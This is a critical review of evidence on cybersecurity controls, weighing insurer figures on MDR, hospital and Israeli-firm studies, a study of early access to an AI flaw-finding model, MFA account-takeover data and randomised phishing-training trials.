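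### Which victims escaped encryption

At-Bay bases its case for MDR mainly on the few Akira victims that escaped full encryption. In the third quarter of 2025, 91% of Akira cases involving SonicWall devices ended in full encryption. Every firm that avoided it had EDR with round-the-clock professional monitoring.

The number of such firms must be small. At-Bay reports $109 million in ransom demands for the year, with an average of $980,000, which implies about 110 cases. If Akira was behind 40% of them and 9% of its victims escaped, that makes about four firms. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the $109 million covers only cases that At-Bay's own response team handled.

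Even four firms would be some evidence. If MDR made no difference and a third of all victims had it, the chance that all four survivors had it would be about 1%, or 13% if 60% of victims had it. At-Bay doesn't say how many of the encrypted firms also had MDR, so MDR's success rate could be 100% or 20%.

Another problem is that At-Bay defines the "high-fidelity" MDR it credits as human experts who spot intruders at night and respond "before encryption could complete". That excludes any service that reacted too late, so the finding could hardly have come out differently. A fair test would classify each firm's monitoring before the attack.

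At-Bay also stresses that two-thirds of Akira's attacks came at night or at weekends, but that is about the share random timing would produce if working hours are 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, since 70% of the week falls outside them. Sophos, a security company that sells MDR, reports that 91% of ransomware attacks start outside those hours, which does suggest that attackers choose quiet times. In either case, a firm that monitors its alerts only in office hours leaves them unwatched for most of the week.

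At-Bay describes one case in which its own MDR service worked. At 2:10 a.m. an intruder with stolen VPN credentials began to probe 126 computers. The team noticed within ten minutes and shut the intruder out within fifteen, before any system was lost. The case shows that MDR can stop an intruder, but a single example can't show how often it does.

At-Bay reports no Akira insurance claims among its MDR customers and a "99.999% incident avoidance rate", but these figures mean little without the number of customers, as the first section showed. A footnote gives the period for the second figure, from the start of the service to 15 December 2025, but doesn't define "incident" or "avoidance". Customers that buy MDR may also be less likely to own a SonicWall, so a useful comparison would be between SonicWall owners with and without MDR. At-Bay may also have counted before some losses were reported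 to it. Coalition's chief underwriting officer argues in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026) that insurance claims normally lag attacks.

Tyra is more moderate than the report. In Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*, he says that MDR has no close substitute, but that firms can get "almost the same level of protection" from a good EDR product if they let it block attacks automatically and watch its alerts closely. This agrees with Marsh's result on blocking mode.

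### Sophos's 97.5%

The most striking figure in favour of MDR comes from a study that Sophos commissioned. In late 2024, the survey firm Vanson Bourne asked 232 organisations with 50 to 3,000 employees about 282 insurance claims made after cyberattacks. Adam's *ROI の定量化* ("Quantifying ROI"), Sophos's account of the study, groups the claims by the protection each organisation had at the time.

| Protection | Firms | Insurance claims | Median amount claimed | Fully recovered within a week |
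|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic endpoint protection only | 63 | 83 | $3,000,000 | 18% |
| With EDR or a broader version of it | 109 | 129 | $500,000 | 27% |
| With MDR | 60 | 70 | $75,000 | 47% |

The median with MDR is 97.5% lower than with basic protection. Sophos reports that its regression models controlled for industry, size, type of insurance and security posture, so the study does more to address confounding than Marsh's or At-Bay's.

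But every firm in it had made an insurance claim, so the study can't show whether MDR makes a claim less likely. Leaving out firms without claims can also distort the comparison of claim amounts. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 firms, one with MDR and one without, each suffer ten attacks costing $3 million apiece. MDR prevents none of the attacks but uncovers twelve minor intrusions, and the firms claim $75,000 for investigating each one. The median claim is then $75,000 with MDR and $3 million without it, exactly the difference that Sophos found, although the MDR group's total losses are $900,000 higher. The bias can also make MDR look less useful than it is, if MDR stops most small attacks completely and only the worst ones lead to claims.

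Sophos's $3 million median for mid-sized firms with basic protection is also suspiciously high. A Verizon study of 69,683 insurance claims found a median of about $283,000 for large enterprises, roughly a tenth of Sophos's figure, according to *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026). The difference may be partly because Vanson Bourne asked firms how much they had claimed, not how much the insurer paid, and asked only about serious attacks.

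The models also predict, oddly, that recovery from ransomware takes longer with EDR (55 days) than with basic protection (40 days). With MDR, they predict 3 days. Sophos suggests that some EDR owners try to handle the attack themselves and call for help too late. That is possible, but it fits poorly with their much smaller insurance claims, and the ransomware subgroups may be too small to give reliable estimates.

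The study also leaves out insurance claims caused by a security vendor's outage, so losses that a security product itself caused could not count against any of the three groups. It covered the twelve months before late 2024, which included the CrowdStrike failure.

Others tend to omit these limits when they repeat the result. Sophos' sales page *Optimize Your Cyber Insurance Position* states that organisations with MDR "claim, on average, 97.5% less" without mentioning that all of these organisations had made a claim. TechTrendsKE's *MDR Users Report 97.5% Fewer Claims Than Endpoint-Only Users* misreports smaller claim amounts as fewer claims, although the study didn't measure the number of claims.

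### Insurers pay when they are wrong

At-Bay sells MDR and Coalition sells a risk management platform, so both gain when their findings persuade firms to buy security services. The usual reply is that they also pay for losses, which gives them a reason to be right that an ordinary vendor lacks. American cyber insurers' losses rose from 48.7% of premiums to 53% in 2025, while prices kept falling (Hinton, 2026, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*). In such a market, an insurer that misjudges which customers are risky loses money. At-Bay also appears to act on its rankings. In an earlier edition, hosted on Google's website, it estimated that a typical company could have saved up to half its premium with the best email product.

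This is a good reason to trust insurers' predictions, but an insurer can predict losses without knowing their cause. If owners of old VPNs make five times as many claims, an insurer should charge them more whether the VPN lets attackers in or only identifies firms that neglect their IT. At-Bay's 2025 report suggests that both happen. It argues that firms with a visible weakness probably have more inside the network, and that criminals use an old VPN as a sign of other outdated technology. A firm that replaced only its VPN would still have those other weaknesses.

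Forensic reports are better evidence of cause than comparisons of rates because they can show which device an intruder came through, and insurers have plenty of them. Woods read Coalition's reports and found that exploited VPNs or firewalls accounted for about half of the incidents and remote access devices for another 20%. Tracing an intruder through a VPN login doesn't establish that the intruder would have failed without the VPN, since a stolen password may also open a remote desktop.

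At-Bay also has more reason to get its premiums right than its published figures, because it loses money on a wrong premium. A large premium discount for MDR customers would therefore be more convincing than the 99.999%, unless the fee for the service covered the discount.

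## Hospitals and Israeli firms: economic studies of whether buying security prevents incidents

Insurers' published figures often leave out the customers who lost nothing. National surveys and hospital records include organisations without losses, and economists have used both to study whether buying security prevents incidents. In the raw data, organisations with more security usually have more incidents. In the Israeli survey that Gandal and colleagues analysed, the published figures imply that about 56% of firms with a full set of six basic controls had to handle an attack within a year, compared with 40% of the other firms.

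A large survey can settle little on its own about whether security products prevent incidents. Jasiak, MacKenzie and Tuvaandorj (2025), in *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security*, analysed 8,377 Canadian enterprises, about a fifth of which reported an incident in 2021. They tested ten kinds of protection, including anti-malware, email security and access controls, while adjusting for size, industry and other technology. None of them significantly predicted incidents. Six were associated with slightly more incidents and four with slightly fewer. Large firms, firms in several industries and firms that keep confidential data in the cloud reported more incidents.

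Security products may prevent incidents even when a study finds no statistically significant effect. The estimate for anti-malware is 3.4 percentage points fewer incidents, but the published p-value implies a range from about 10 points fewer to 3 points more. A true reduction of 10 points would be a large share of all incidents, and this survey could still have failed to detect it.

The same caution applies to the study's positive findings. Jasiak and colleagues conclude that cyber insurance and a mostly female security team reduce the likelihood of incidents, but both results pass only the lenient 10% threshold. The analysis includes 28 security-related variables, so about three should pass that threshold by chance, and three did. They also acknowledge that they can't rule out reverse causation.

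### More security and more breaches in American hospitals

Following the same organisations for years should help with that problem. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) tracked American hospitals from 2005 to 2013, almost 4,000 at the start and 5,882 at the end. They counted how many security technologies each hospital ran, such as firewalls, encryption, intrusion detection and fingerprint readers, and matched these counts with 938 publicly reported data breaches.

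Hospitals with more security technologies had more breaches, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach in 2005 and about 65% higher odds by 2013.

Angst and colleagues explain this by arguing that many hospitals adopt technology symbolically, buying products to satisfy regulators or the public without building them into daily work. Substantive adopters train their staff and change their routines. They report that security spending is associated with ever more breaches among symbolic adopters, while the trend levels off after about a year among substantive ones.

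The distinction is plausible, but nobody observed which hospitals were symbolic adopters. A statistical model sorted the hospitals into two groups by how their breaches changed over time. Angst and colleagues named the group with the steep rise "symbolic", so it is unsurprising that symbolic adopters had more breaches. Only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach in 2013, but the model estimates that the symbolic group's breach probability that year was 38 percentage points higher than the other group's. If the model is roughly right, at most one hospital in 18 was a symbolic adopter.

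Angst and colleagues checked whether the groups differ in ways that fit their theory. As they predicted, the symbolic group contained more hospitals that were small, old, for-profit or slow to adopt new IT. It also contained fewer teaching hospitals, which they had not predicted. The central comparison is weaker, because the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the gap between the two groups. The effect of security technology on the breach trend was 0.06 in the symbolic group and 0.02 in the substantive one.

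How the study counted breaches may explain part of the main result. It recorded a breach at a hospital chain once for every hospital in the chain, because most chains share a patient index. The yearly total jumped from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006 and fell back to 37 in 2007, which looks more like a few breaches at big chains than hundreds of separate events. Under this method, a hospital in a chain of 100 is also counted as having every breach at the other 99. If big chains also use more security technology, the technology will be correlated with breaches even if it has no effect on them.

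Hospital size is a related problem. Large hospitals hold more records, employ more people and buy more products, but the model doesn't adjust the link between technology and breaches for size. It uses size only afterwards, to describe the two groups. Intrusion detection may also reveal breaches that would go unnoticed at hospitals without it.

Reverse causation seems a less likely explanation, because Angst and colleagues got much the same result when they compared each year's technology with later years' breaches. They suggest instead that publicity about new security systems attracts hackers. The study supports the modest conclusion that owning more products did not lead to fewer reported breaches. The headline of a University of Notre Dame news article by Roddel (2018), *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*, goes further than the data, which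 do not count attacks and include breaches that insiders caused by accident.

### Spending before a breach and after one

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, reached a more favourable result from similar records. They separated what hospitals spent before any breach (proactive) from what they spent after one (reactive). The sample covered 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*.

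They compare hazards, the rates at which hospitals that have so far avoided a breach suffer one. A hazard ratio below 1 means a lower rate. In a version of the analysis that estimates what each hospital's controls cost, each extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a 4% lower hazard (a ratio of 0.960). For reactive spending the ratio was 0.998, practically no effect.

Proactive spending by definition comes before a breach, so the breach can't have caused it, as it might have in the Canadian survey. The model also adjusts for the number of beds, one of its strongest predictors of a breach, and includes a correction for hospitals' choice of when to invest. According to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a course summary of the study, security spending had more effect on failures caused from outside than on internal ones. One would expect this if firewalls and intrusion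 detection were responsible, whereas good management in general should reduce both.

The study is stronger evidence that spending before a breach helps than that spending after one is wasted. Hospitals that spend reactively have already had a breach, so they may be riskier for reasons that no purchase removes, which would make the products they buy look less effective. The difference between the two effects is also uncertain, with a p-value of about 0.08 based on the published margins of error.

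The 4% reduction also shrank to about 1% for hospitals under a legal mandate. Kwon and Johnson conclude that voluntary investments work better than forced ones. But in their model, hospitals under a mandate start with a much lower hazard, so their extra spending may have had less left to prevent.

The two hospital studies disagree partly because their counts of breached hospitals differ. For 2005 to 2010, Angst and colleagues found 515 hospitals with at least one breach. Kwon and Johnson found 234 in the same databases, apparently because they didn't assign a chain's breach to all its hospitals. Assigning it to all of them more than doubles the number of breached hospitals, which can easily change the sign of a small effect.

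Outside healthcare, Li, Leung and Yue (2023), in *Where is IT in Information Security?*, followed 260 listed American firms for eight years. They concluded that investing in security measures may not prevent breaches unless the firm also has high security awareness, which resembles the argument about substantive adoption. Their measure of awareness is just as indirect, since, according to Gandal and colleagues, they count security-related terms in a firm's regulatory filings. A firm may use more of these terms because it takes security seriously or because its lawyers are cautious.

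### How a government directive can stand in for chance

Gandal and colleagues tried to get closer to a randomised trial. The Israeli statistics office surveyed 2,500 private businesses with more than ten employees, and 2,020 replied, a high rate because the law required it. The survey listed 20 security controls, and firms answered yes or no to each. The average firm in the analysis had 15.

Each additional control was associated with 2.3 percentage points more incidents, even after adjustment for size, revenue, industry and internet use. To find out whether this relationship was causal, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much security a firm has but affects incidents in no other way. A lottery for free firewalls would be ideal. If the winners then had fewer incidents than the losers, only the firewalls could explain it, because winning has no other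 effect on incidents.

In place of random assignment, the study used guidelines of more than 140 pages that Israel's National Cyber Directorate published in June 2017. The survey asked firms whether they knew of the guidelines and, if so, whether they had implemented them fully, partly or not at all. The analysis could include only the 993 firms that knew of them. The guidelines came out at least a year and a half before the period in which the survey counted incidents, so firms that implemented them had probably strengthened their security before that period began.

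The simplest version of the calculation needs only four numbers.

| | Fully implemented (384 firms) | Partly or not implemented (609 firms) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of controls | 15.8 | 14.7 | 1.1 more |
| Firms with an incident | 42% | 49% | 7 points fewer |

The method assumes that the extra 1.1 controls caused the whole 7-point difference. Dividing 7 by 1.1 gives about 6 percentage points fewer incidents for each extra control. When Gandal and colleagues adjusted for the firms' other characteristics, implementers had 1.24 more controls, and the effect was 4.7 points per control.

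They then applied these estimates to the riskiest firms, which are large, earn high revenues and rely heavily on the internet. Having 18 of the 20 controls instead of 13 would lower such a firm's chance of an incident from 81% to 58%. Having all six basic controls would lower it from 80% to 42%. The six are a strong password policy, regular updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that the manufacturer still supports, and encryption.

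These effects are large but imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for one extra control runs from about 10 points fewer incidents to 1 point more. For all six basic controls, it runs from 81 points fewer to 5 points more. Gandal and colleagues call the results significant based on a one-sided test, which can detect only a reduction. The usual two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.09.

The two headline results also rest on the same difference in incidents. After adjustment, implementers' incident rate was about 5.8 percentage points lower. Dividing that by their 1.24 extra controls gives the first result. Implementers were also 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six basic controls, and dividing 5.8 by 0.154 gives the 38-point drop in the second. The second calculation attributes the whole difference to the six controls, even if implementers' other controls caused part of it.

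An earlier version, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions on Incidents in Israeli Enterprises* (Gandal, Riordan and colleagues, 2022), shows how much the figures depend on such choices. It used the same survey with four basic controls and a different statistical model. The riskiest firms' chance of an incident fell from 94% to 70%, a drop of 24 points instead of 38. For large firms with little internet presence, it fell from 69% to 21%. One of the four controls was backups, which can't keep an attacker out, and the published version replaced them with controls that can.

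### Were the implementers just more careful?

The calculation is valid only if implementing the guidelines affects incidents through the controls alone. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and argue that vigilance prevents incidents only by leading the firm to adopt precautions. But a vigilant firm, like the skilled IT team in the first section, may also configure its products properly, check its alerts and close old accounts, none of which a yes/no list captures.

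A modest amount of such care would weaken the result considerably. If it lowered incidents by 3 points on its own, the controls would account for the other 2.8 of the 5.8 points, or about 2.3 points per control instead of 4.7. If it accounted for all 5.8 points, the controls would have no effect.

Something other than the number of controls may matter. Among surveyed firms with all six basic controls, 47% of implementers had an incident, against 65% of the rest. Having the controls can't explain the gap, because both groups reported all six. Gandal and colleagues attribute it to timing, since implementers already had the controls while many of the others added them after an attack. That may be right, but the same gap would appear if implementers used the controls better.

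International firms may also distort the comparison. They make up 41% of implementers and 47% of the other firms, and in the 2022 version they were significantly more likely to have an incident. The published regression doesn't adjust for whether a firm is international. If being international raised a firm's chance of an incident by 20 percentage points, this imbalance could account for about 1.2 of the 5.8 points.

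The estimates could also be too low, because some firms may have implemented the guidelines in response to an attack, which would make implementation look less useful than it was. Gandal and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as conservative. Their argument doesn't address the possibility that firms following the guidelines were also more careful in ways the study didn't measure, which would make the estimates too large.

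Another weakness is that the study counts failed attacks as incidents. Only about 46 firms reported harm, too few for a separate analysis. A control that blocks attacks automatically may spare staff the work of handling them without preventing any loss. The results support the view that firms with broadly better security have fewer attacks to deal with. Gandal and colleagues draw no conclusions about particular controls, so a vendor can't cite the 38-point drop as evidence for its own product.

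### What ransomware victims buy afterwards

All these studies have to rely on guesses about how much firms buy in response to an attack. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) measured it. The study matched each of 102 American organisations that publicly disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 with one of similar size in the same narrow industry that had not. A commercial database listed the security products each organisation used in 2018 and 2022.

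Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much the two groups changed.

| Average number of security products | 2018 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware victims | 2.43 | 6.51 | +4.08 |
| Matched organisations | 2.46 | 5.11 | +2.65 |
| Difference | −0.03 | +1.40 | +1.43 |

The database changed its product categories between the two years, so the growth within each group means little. But the change applied to both groups, so subtracting one group's growth from the other's removes it and leaves the effect of the attack, provided that the victims would have bought as much as their matches without the attacks. Hajizada and colleagues had only one year of data from before the attacks, so they couldn't check whether the two groups had been growing at the same pace.

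The extra 1.4 products could be due to chance, but the broader coverage probably isn't. Hajizada and colleagues looked at four core categories: firewalls, identity management, endpoint security and central log monitoring. Victims' average coverage rose from 1.31 categories to 1.91, while the matched organisations stayed at about 1.4. Data from 2022 alone would therefore have shown an association between broader protection and ransomware.

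Victims also moved towards the largest vendors and those that sell several kinds of security product. Comparisons of brands can therefore suffer from the same problem. If firms switch to a market leader after an attack, a later survey will find many past victims among that vendor's customers. Firms also hire more IT and security staff after a breach, according to research by Bana and colleagues (2025) cited by Hajizada and colleagues.

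Future victims owned as many security products in 2018 as the other organisations did, but the sample is too small to conclude that the products don't protect against ransomware. If each product lowered the risk by 10%, five together would cut it by 41%. Yet victims would have owned only about half a product fewer on average, given how widely the numbers vary. A study with 102 organisations in each group can't reliably detect such a gap. The database may also miss some products, and it doesn't record whether organisations had configured them well.

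### A product that firms could not simply buy

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding software flaws. Mosk (2026) used the launch for another difference-in-differences study, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* Because Anthropic decided who got the model, a firm could not buy it after an attack. The main comparison group was Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's rules excluded.

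Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the excluded firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from a starting rate of 1.4%.

That last figure doesn't show a drop in attacks. The share fell because the total number of disclosed flaws grew, while the number exploited stayed the same. For example, if attackers exploit 14 flaws both before and after a firm's disclosures rise from 1,000 to 2,500, the share drops from 1.4% to 0.56%. The additional flaws were mostly ones that attackers had not yet found. Fixing them may prevent later attacks, but a study of the first few months can't show whether it does.

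Anthropic didn't choose the firms at random, and China has different disclosure rules. Mosk found no sign that Chinese disclosure tightened around the launch, and a comparison with large firms outside China also showed a falling share. The study covers flaws in vendors' software, not incidents at the firms that use it, which is a bigger limit for a buyer. Those firms benefit from a fix only once they install it, and Mosk has no data on whether they did.

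## Login checks and phishing training: two controls measured on individual users

Costly incidents are rare at any one firm, but studies of individual users can draw on far more data. Microsoft runs the login service for hundreds of millions of business accounts, and a large employer can send a fake phishing email to thousands of staff and count the clicks. Researchers have used such data to test MFA and phishing training, which most of Marsh's clients already have. MFA looks much more effective in studies of accounts than in comparisons of firms. Training looks better in comparisons of firms, where those that train their staff have fewer insured events, but in randomised trials it barely changes what staff do.

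### MFA on Microsoft and Google accounts

Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, estimated how often attackers took over business accounts at Microsoft, their employer, between April and September 2022. Many victims change their password and tell nobody, so Microsoft can't just count takeovers. The study started with suspicious activity that specialists had reviewed by hand. It then used a random sample of accounts to estimate what share of all takeovers the reviewers had found, and scaled up the number of confirmed cases accordingly.

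| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers that reviewers confirmed | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share of all takeovers they found | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Estimated takeovers in total | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Share of accounts taken over | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

Dividing 0.0079 by 1.0071 gives a relative risk of about 0.008, or a reduction of 99.22%. The published rates imply about 750 million accounts with MFA and 700 million without, so before scaling, the confirmed takeovers would give a reduction of about 91%. The rest comes from the estimate that reviewers missed a far larger share of takeovers on accounts without MFA, which Meyer and colleagues don't explain. Organisations that switch on MFA may also protect their accounts better in other ways.

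A smaller test in the same paper avoids most of these problems. It covers 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers had tried to use a leaked password. MFA stopped 98.6% of the attacks, most of which would probably have succeeded without it, because the attackers had the right password. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, and Microsoft's authenticator app failed in just under 1%. The paper's description of text messages as "40.8% less effective" compares these failure rates, and both methods stopped more than 98% of the attacks.

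Google asks for extra proof of identity when a login looks suspicious, for example because it comes from a new country. In the Google study *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) identified logins in early 2018 by automated bots, by phishers with stolen passwords, and by attackers targeting a particular person. They then counted how often each kind of check kept out each kind of attacker.

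| Extra check | Bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% | 94% | – |
| Security key (a small device that the user plugs in) | 100% | 100% | – |
| Asking for the user's phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Asking where the user last logged in | 100% | 10% | – |

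In its summary, the study reports that checks using a phone or other device block 94% of phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Each figure is the rate for the weakest such check, which was authenticator codes for phishing and text messages for targeted attacks, so a firm that uses phone prompts can expect better protection than either figure. Security keys have the best record, but so few attackers faced one that the margin of error for phishing is 28 percentage points. Questions about personal facts do badly because an attacker can use a phishing page to ask the victim for the same facts.

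These rates are per check, and a determined attacker tries again. The 214 targeted accounts faced 453 checks in total. If a text-message code stops 76% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a second try raises the attacker's chance of success from 24% to 42%. The rates also count a check as having stopped the attacker if the attacker skipped it and tried a different one. Counted by account, Google's whole system, including the weaker checks, kept out 92% of phishing attacks.

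### Why a firm gets less than 99%

An intruder usually needs only one account to get into a firm. The next table applies Microsoft's two takeover rates to an invented firm with 200 accounts over the same five months, assuming that takeovers are independent.

| Accounts with MFA | Expected takeovers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.01 | 87% |
| 190 of 200 | 0.12 | 11% |
| All 200 | 0.016 | 1.6% |

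A takeover is about seven times as likely with ten accounts exempt as with full coverage. The real difference may be larger, because attackers look for exempt accounts.

Firms have practical reasons to make exceptions to login checks. Software that logs in by itself can't answer a phone prompt, and people often fail to complete one. In the Google data, apparently legitimate users logging in from an unfamiliar device passed only 38% of phone prompts and 62% of text-message checks. More than 97% of users still got into their accounts within a short time, but each failure can lead to a call to IT and pressure for an exemption.

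Attackers can also bypass MFA even when it is in place on every account. Some older email protocols accept a password alone, so an attacker who has the password can log in through them without a second check. In 2025, NetDiligence's panel of ransomware investigators warned about these protocols and about text-message codes still in use.

Attackers can also get around MFA by stealing the session. After a login, the website gives the browser a small file, called a session cookie, so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. An attacker who copies the cookie can use the account without a password or a code. Phishers can get it with a fake page that relays everything between the victim and the real site, including the code. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) lists phishing and session hijacking as ways past MFA. A security key blocks the fake-page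 attack because it checks the web address before it responds, but it can't protect a cookie that malware has copied from the computer.

Attackers can also avoid the login. Most ransomware attacks in At-Bay's 2025 records came through VPNs. MFA on the VPN would stop an intruder with a stolen password, but not one who exploits a flaw in the device's software. At-Bay's published figures don't separate the two, so they can't show how many of these attacks MFA would have prevented.

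Together, these gaps could explain why Marsh found a much weaker effect than the account studies did. Suppose that 40% of a firm's losses begin with a stolen password, that MFA covers four-fifths of the logins involved, and that it stops 95% of the attacks it faces. Losses would then fall by 30%, a relative risk of 0.70, close to the 0.69 that corresponds to Marsh's score of 1.44 for all three MFA measures. The shares are invented, but none is extreme. Woods and Seymour add in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* that Marsh's clients may be larger firms facing more capable attackers, who can, for instance, take over an employee's phone number to receive the codes.

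The account studies are good evidence that MFA works where it applies. A firm that already has MFA would probably gain more from removing exemptions and old login methods than from buying another login product.

### Phishing training in randomised trials

Many employers use embedded training, in which they send staff fake phishing emails and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks. Because clicks are common, a single large employer has enough staff for a randomised trial.

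UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, ran a randomised trial of phishing training on 19,789 employees in 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results. The hospital divided staff into five groups and sent each person one fake phishing email a month for eight months. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, anyone who clicked saw a static training page or an interactive exercise, either in a general version or in one that explained the email they had just fallen for.

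Across the ten emails in the trial, an average of 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, the researchers found that training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The choice of email mattered far more than training: fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about a new vacation policy.

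More than half of the training visits ended within ten seconds, and staff completed the training in only 24% of them. The training also reached only those who clicked a phishing link. About 10% of staff clicked in a typical campaign, though 56% had clicked at least once by the end of the study.

The hospital's compulsory annual course showed no benefit either. Staff who had just taken it clicked phishing links as often as those who had taken it a year earlier. Ho and colleagues reason that any benefit should fade over the year, as it does in studies that quiz people after training. But everyone had to take the course, so the comparison would not detect a lasting benefit.

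An earlier trial found that training made employees fall for phishing emails more often. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large logistics, finance and transport company for 15 months, during which the company sent each of them eight fake phishing emails. Half the employees were assigned to see a training page if they fell for one by entering a password or enabling a malicious attachment. The group with training fell for the emails 2,730 times, 27% more than the 2,155 times in the group without it.

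The researchers suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. The survey had only 151 complete responses, so it suggests this cause but doesn't prove it.

A later trial by the same group had a more favourable result. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Among employees who fell for at least one, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of the group given ordinary embedded training. The trained group's rate was more than 90% lower, but these percentages represent only about ten people out of 127 and one out of 151. The shares that fell for two were almost the same, at 23.6% and 21.2%.

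Another group in this trial received an email the next morning instead of a training page. The email, copied to their manager, warned that a second failure would mean compulsory training. This group fell for later phishing emails about as rarely as the group with the page, and clicked on fewer of them. The researchers conclude that embedded training works as a reminder and that its content adds little.

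Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested training that staff had to take before a fake email arrived. Their trial sent one fake email to each of 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. About half watched videos and took a quiz, and nearly all the others also did interactive exercises. A control group of 462 had no training until afterwards.

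| Trial | Outcome | With training | Without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Clicked, average of ten emails | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Lain and colleagues, 15-month trial | Fell for an email, share of emails sent | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| Lain and colleagues, three-email trial | Fell for all three, among those who fell for any | 0.7% | 7.9% |
| Rozema and Davis | Clicked on the one email | 10.5% | 9.8% |

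Rozema and Davis's control group was too small to rule out a small benefit from training, though they present their result as confirmation that training doesn't work. Their published rates give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of training that runs from about 2 percentage points fewer clicks to 3.5 points more. The 1.7-point reduction at UC San Diego Health lies inside that range, so the two trials are consistent. Both results make a large reduction in clicks unlikely, at least for these kinds of training.

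### Why do trained firms have fewer insured events?

Marsh's 2025 study ranked staff training among the most effective controls. In Marsh's 2023 study, firms that sent test phishing emails at least once a year had 43% fewer events than other firms. Ho and colleagues also cite Kweon and colleagues' study of 7,089 Korean organisations, in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents.

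Training is unlikely to have caused a difference as large as Marsh's 43%. At UC San Diego Health, the trained groups clicked on phishing links about 12% less often than the control group. If half of all insured events began with a phishing email, and those events fell in proportion to clicks, training would prevent about 6% of all events.

The most likely explanation is confounding by how well firms are run. As with hardening, Marsh's comparison depends on a small minority of clients, the 11% that sent no test emails, and those firms were probably worse run in other ways too. The trials avoid this problem because they compare people at the same employer, with the same filters and IT department.

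The outcomes also differ, because insured events include fraud in which an employee pays a fake invoice without clicking on anything. Training staff to phone the supplier first could prevent such losses, but none of the four trials measured this. Clicks can also overstate the danger, because many people who click a link stop before they enter a password. In the 15-month trial, about 27% of clicks went no further.

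Faster reporting could be a third reason. If one employee reports a phishing email within minutes, the IT department can delete it from everyone else's inbox, so training that speeds up reporting could protect the firm even if just as many people click. Reporting itself clearly has value. Lain and colleagues gave staff in their 15-month trial a button for reporting suspicious emails, and about 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes. They estimate that if 100 people received the same phishing email, the company would get 8 to 25 reports, very probably including one within five minutes.

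But trained and untrained staff both had the button, and there is little evidence that training makes people use it more. Rozema and Davis found that 9.7% of trained staff reported the fake email, compared with 8.9% of the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. A poster abstract published by CERIAS (2026), Purdue University's security research centre, appears to describe the same experiment but reports 37% more reporting after interactive training than in the control group. In the full paper, the rates for those groups are 9.9% and 8.9%, which is 11% more. Ho and colleagues didn't study reporting.

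### The case for training

Supporters of training can fairly object that these trials had no truly untrained group. Everyone at UC San Diego Health had to take the annual course, and the company in the three-email trial gave its staff yearly refreshers. The trials with embedded training therefore measured what an extra web page adds. Staff assigned to training also worked alongside the control group and may have warned them, which would make training look less useful than it is. A trial that assigned whole firms or offices to training would avoid this, but it would need many of them.

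Better training might also achieve more. At UC San Diego Health, staff who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than those who saw one without finishing it. People who finish such exercises may be more careful, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because staff who completed the static page did no better than those who closed it. However, making people finish may not help. In the three-email trial, compulsory training for those who had failed twice brought no significant improvement.

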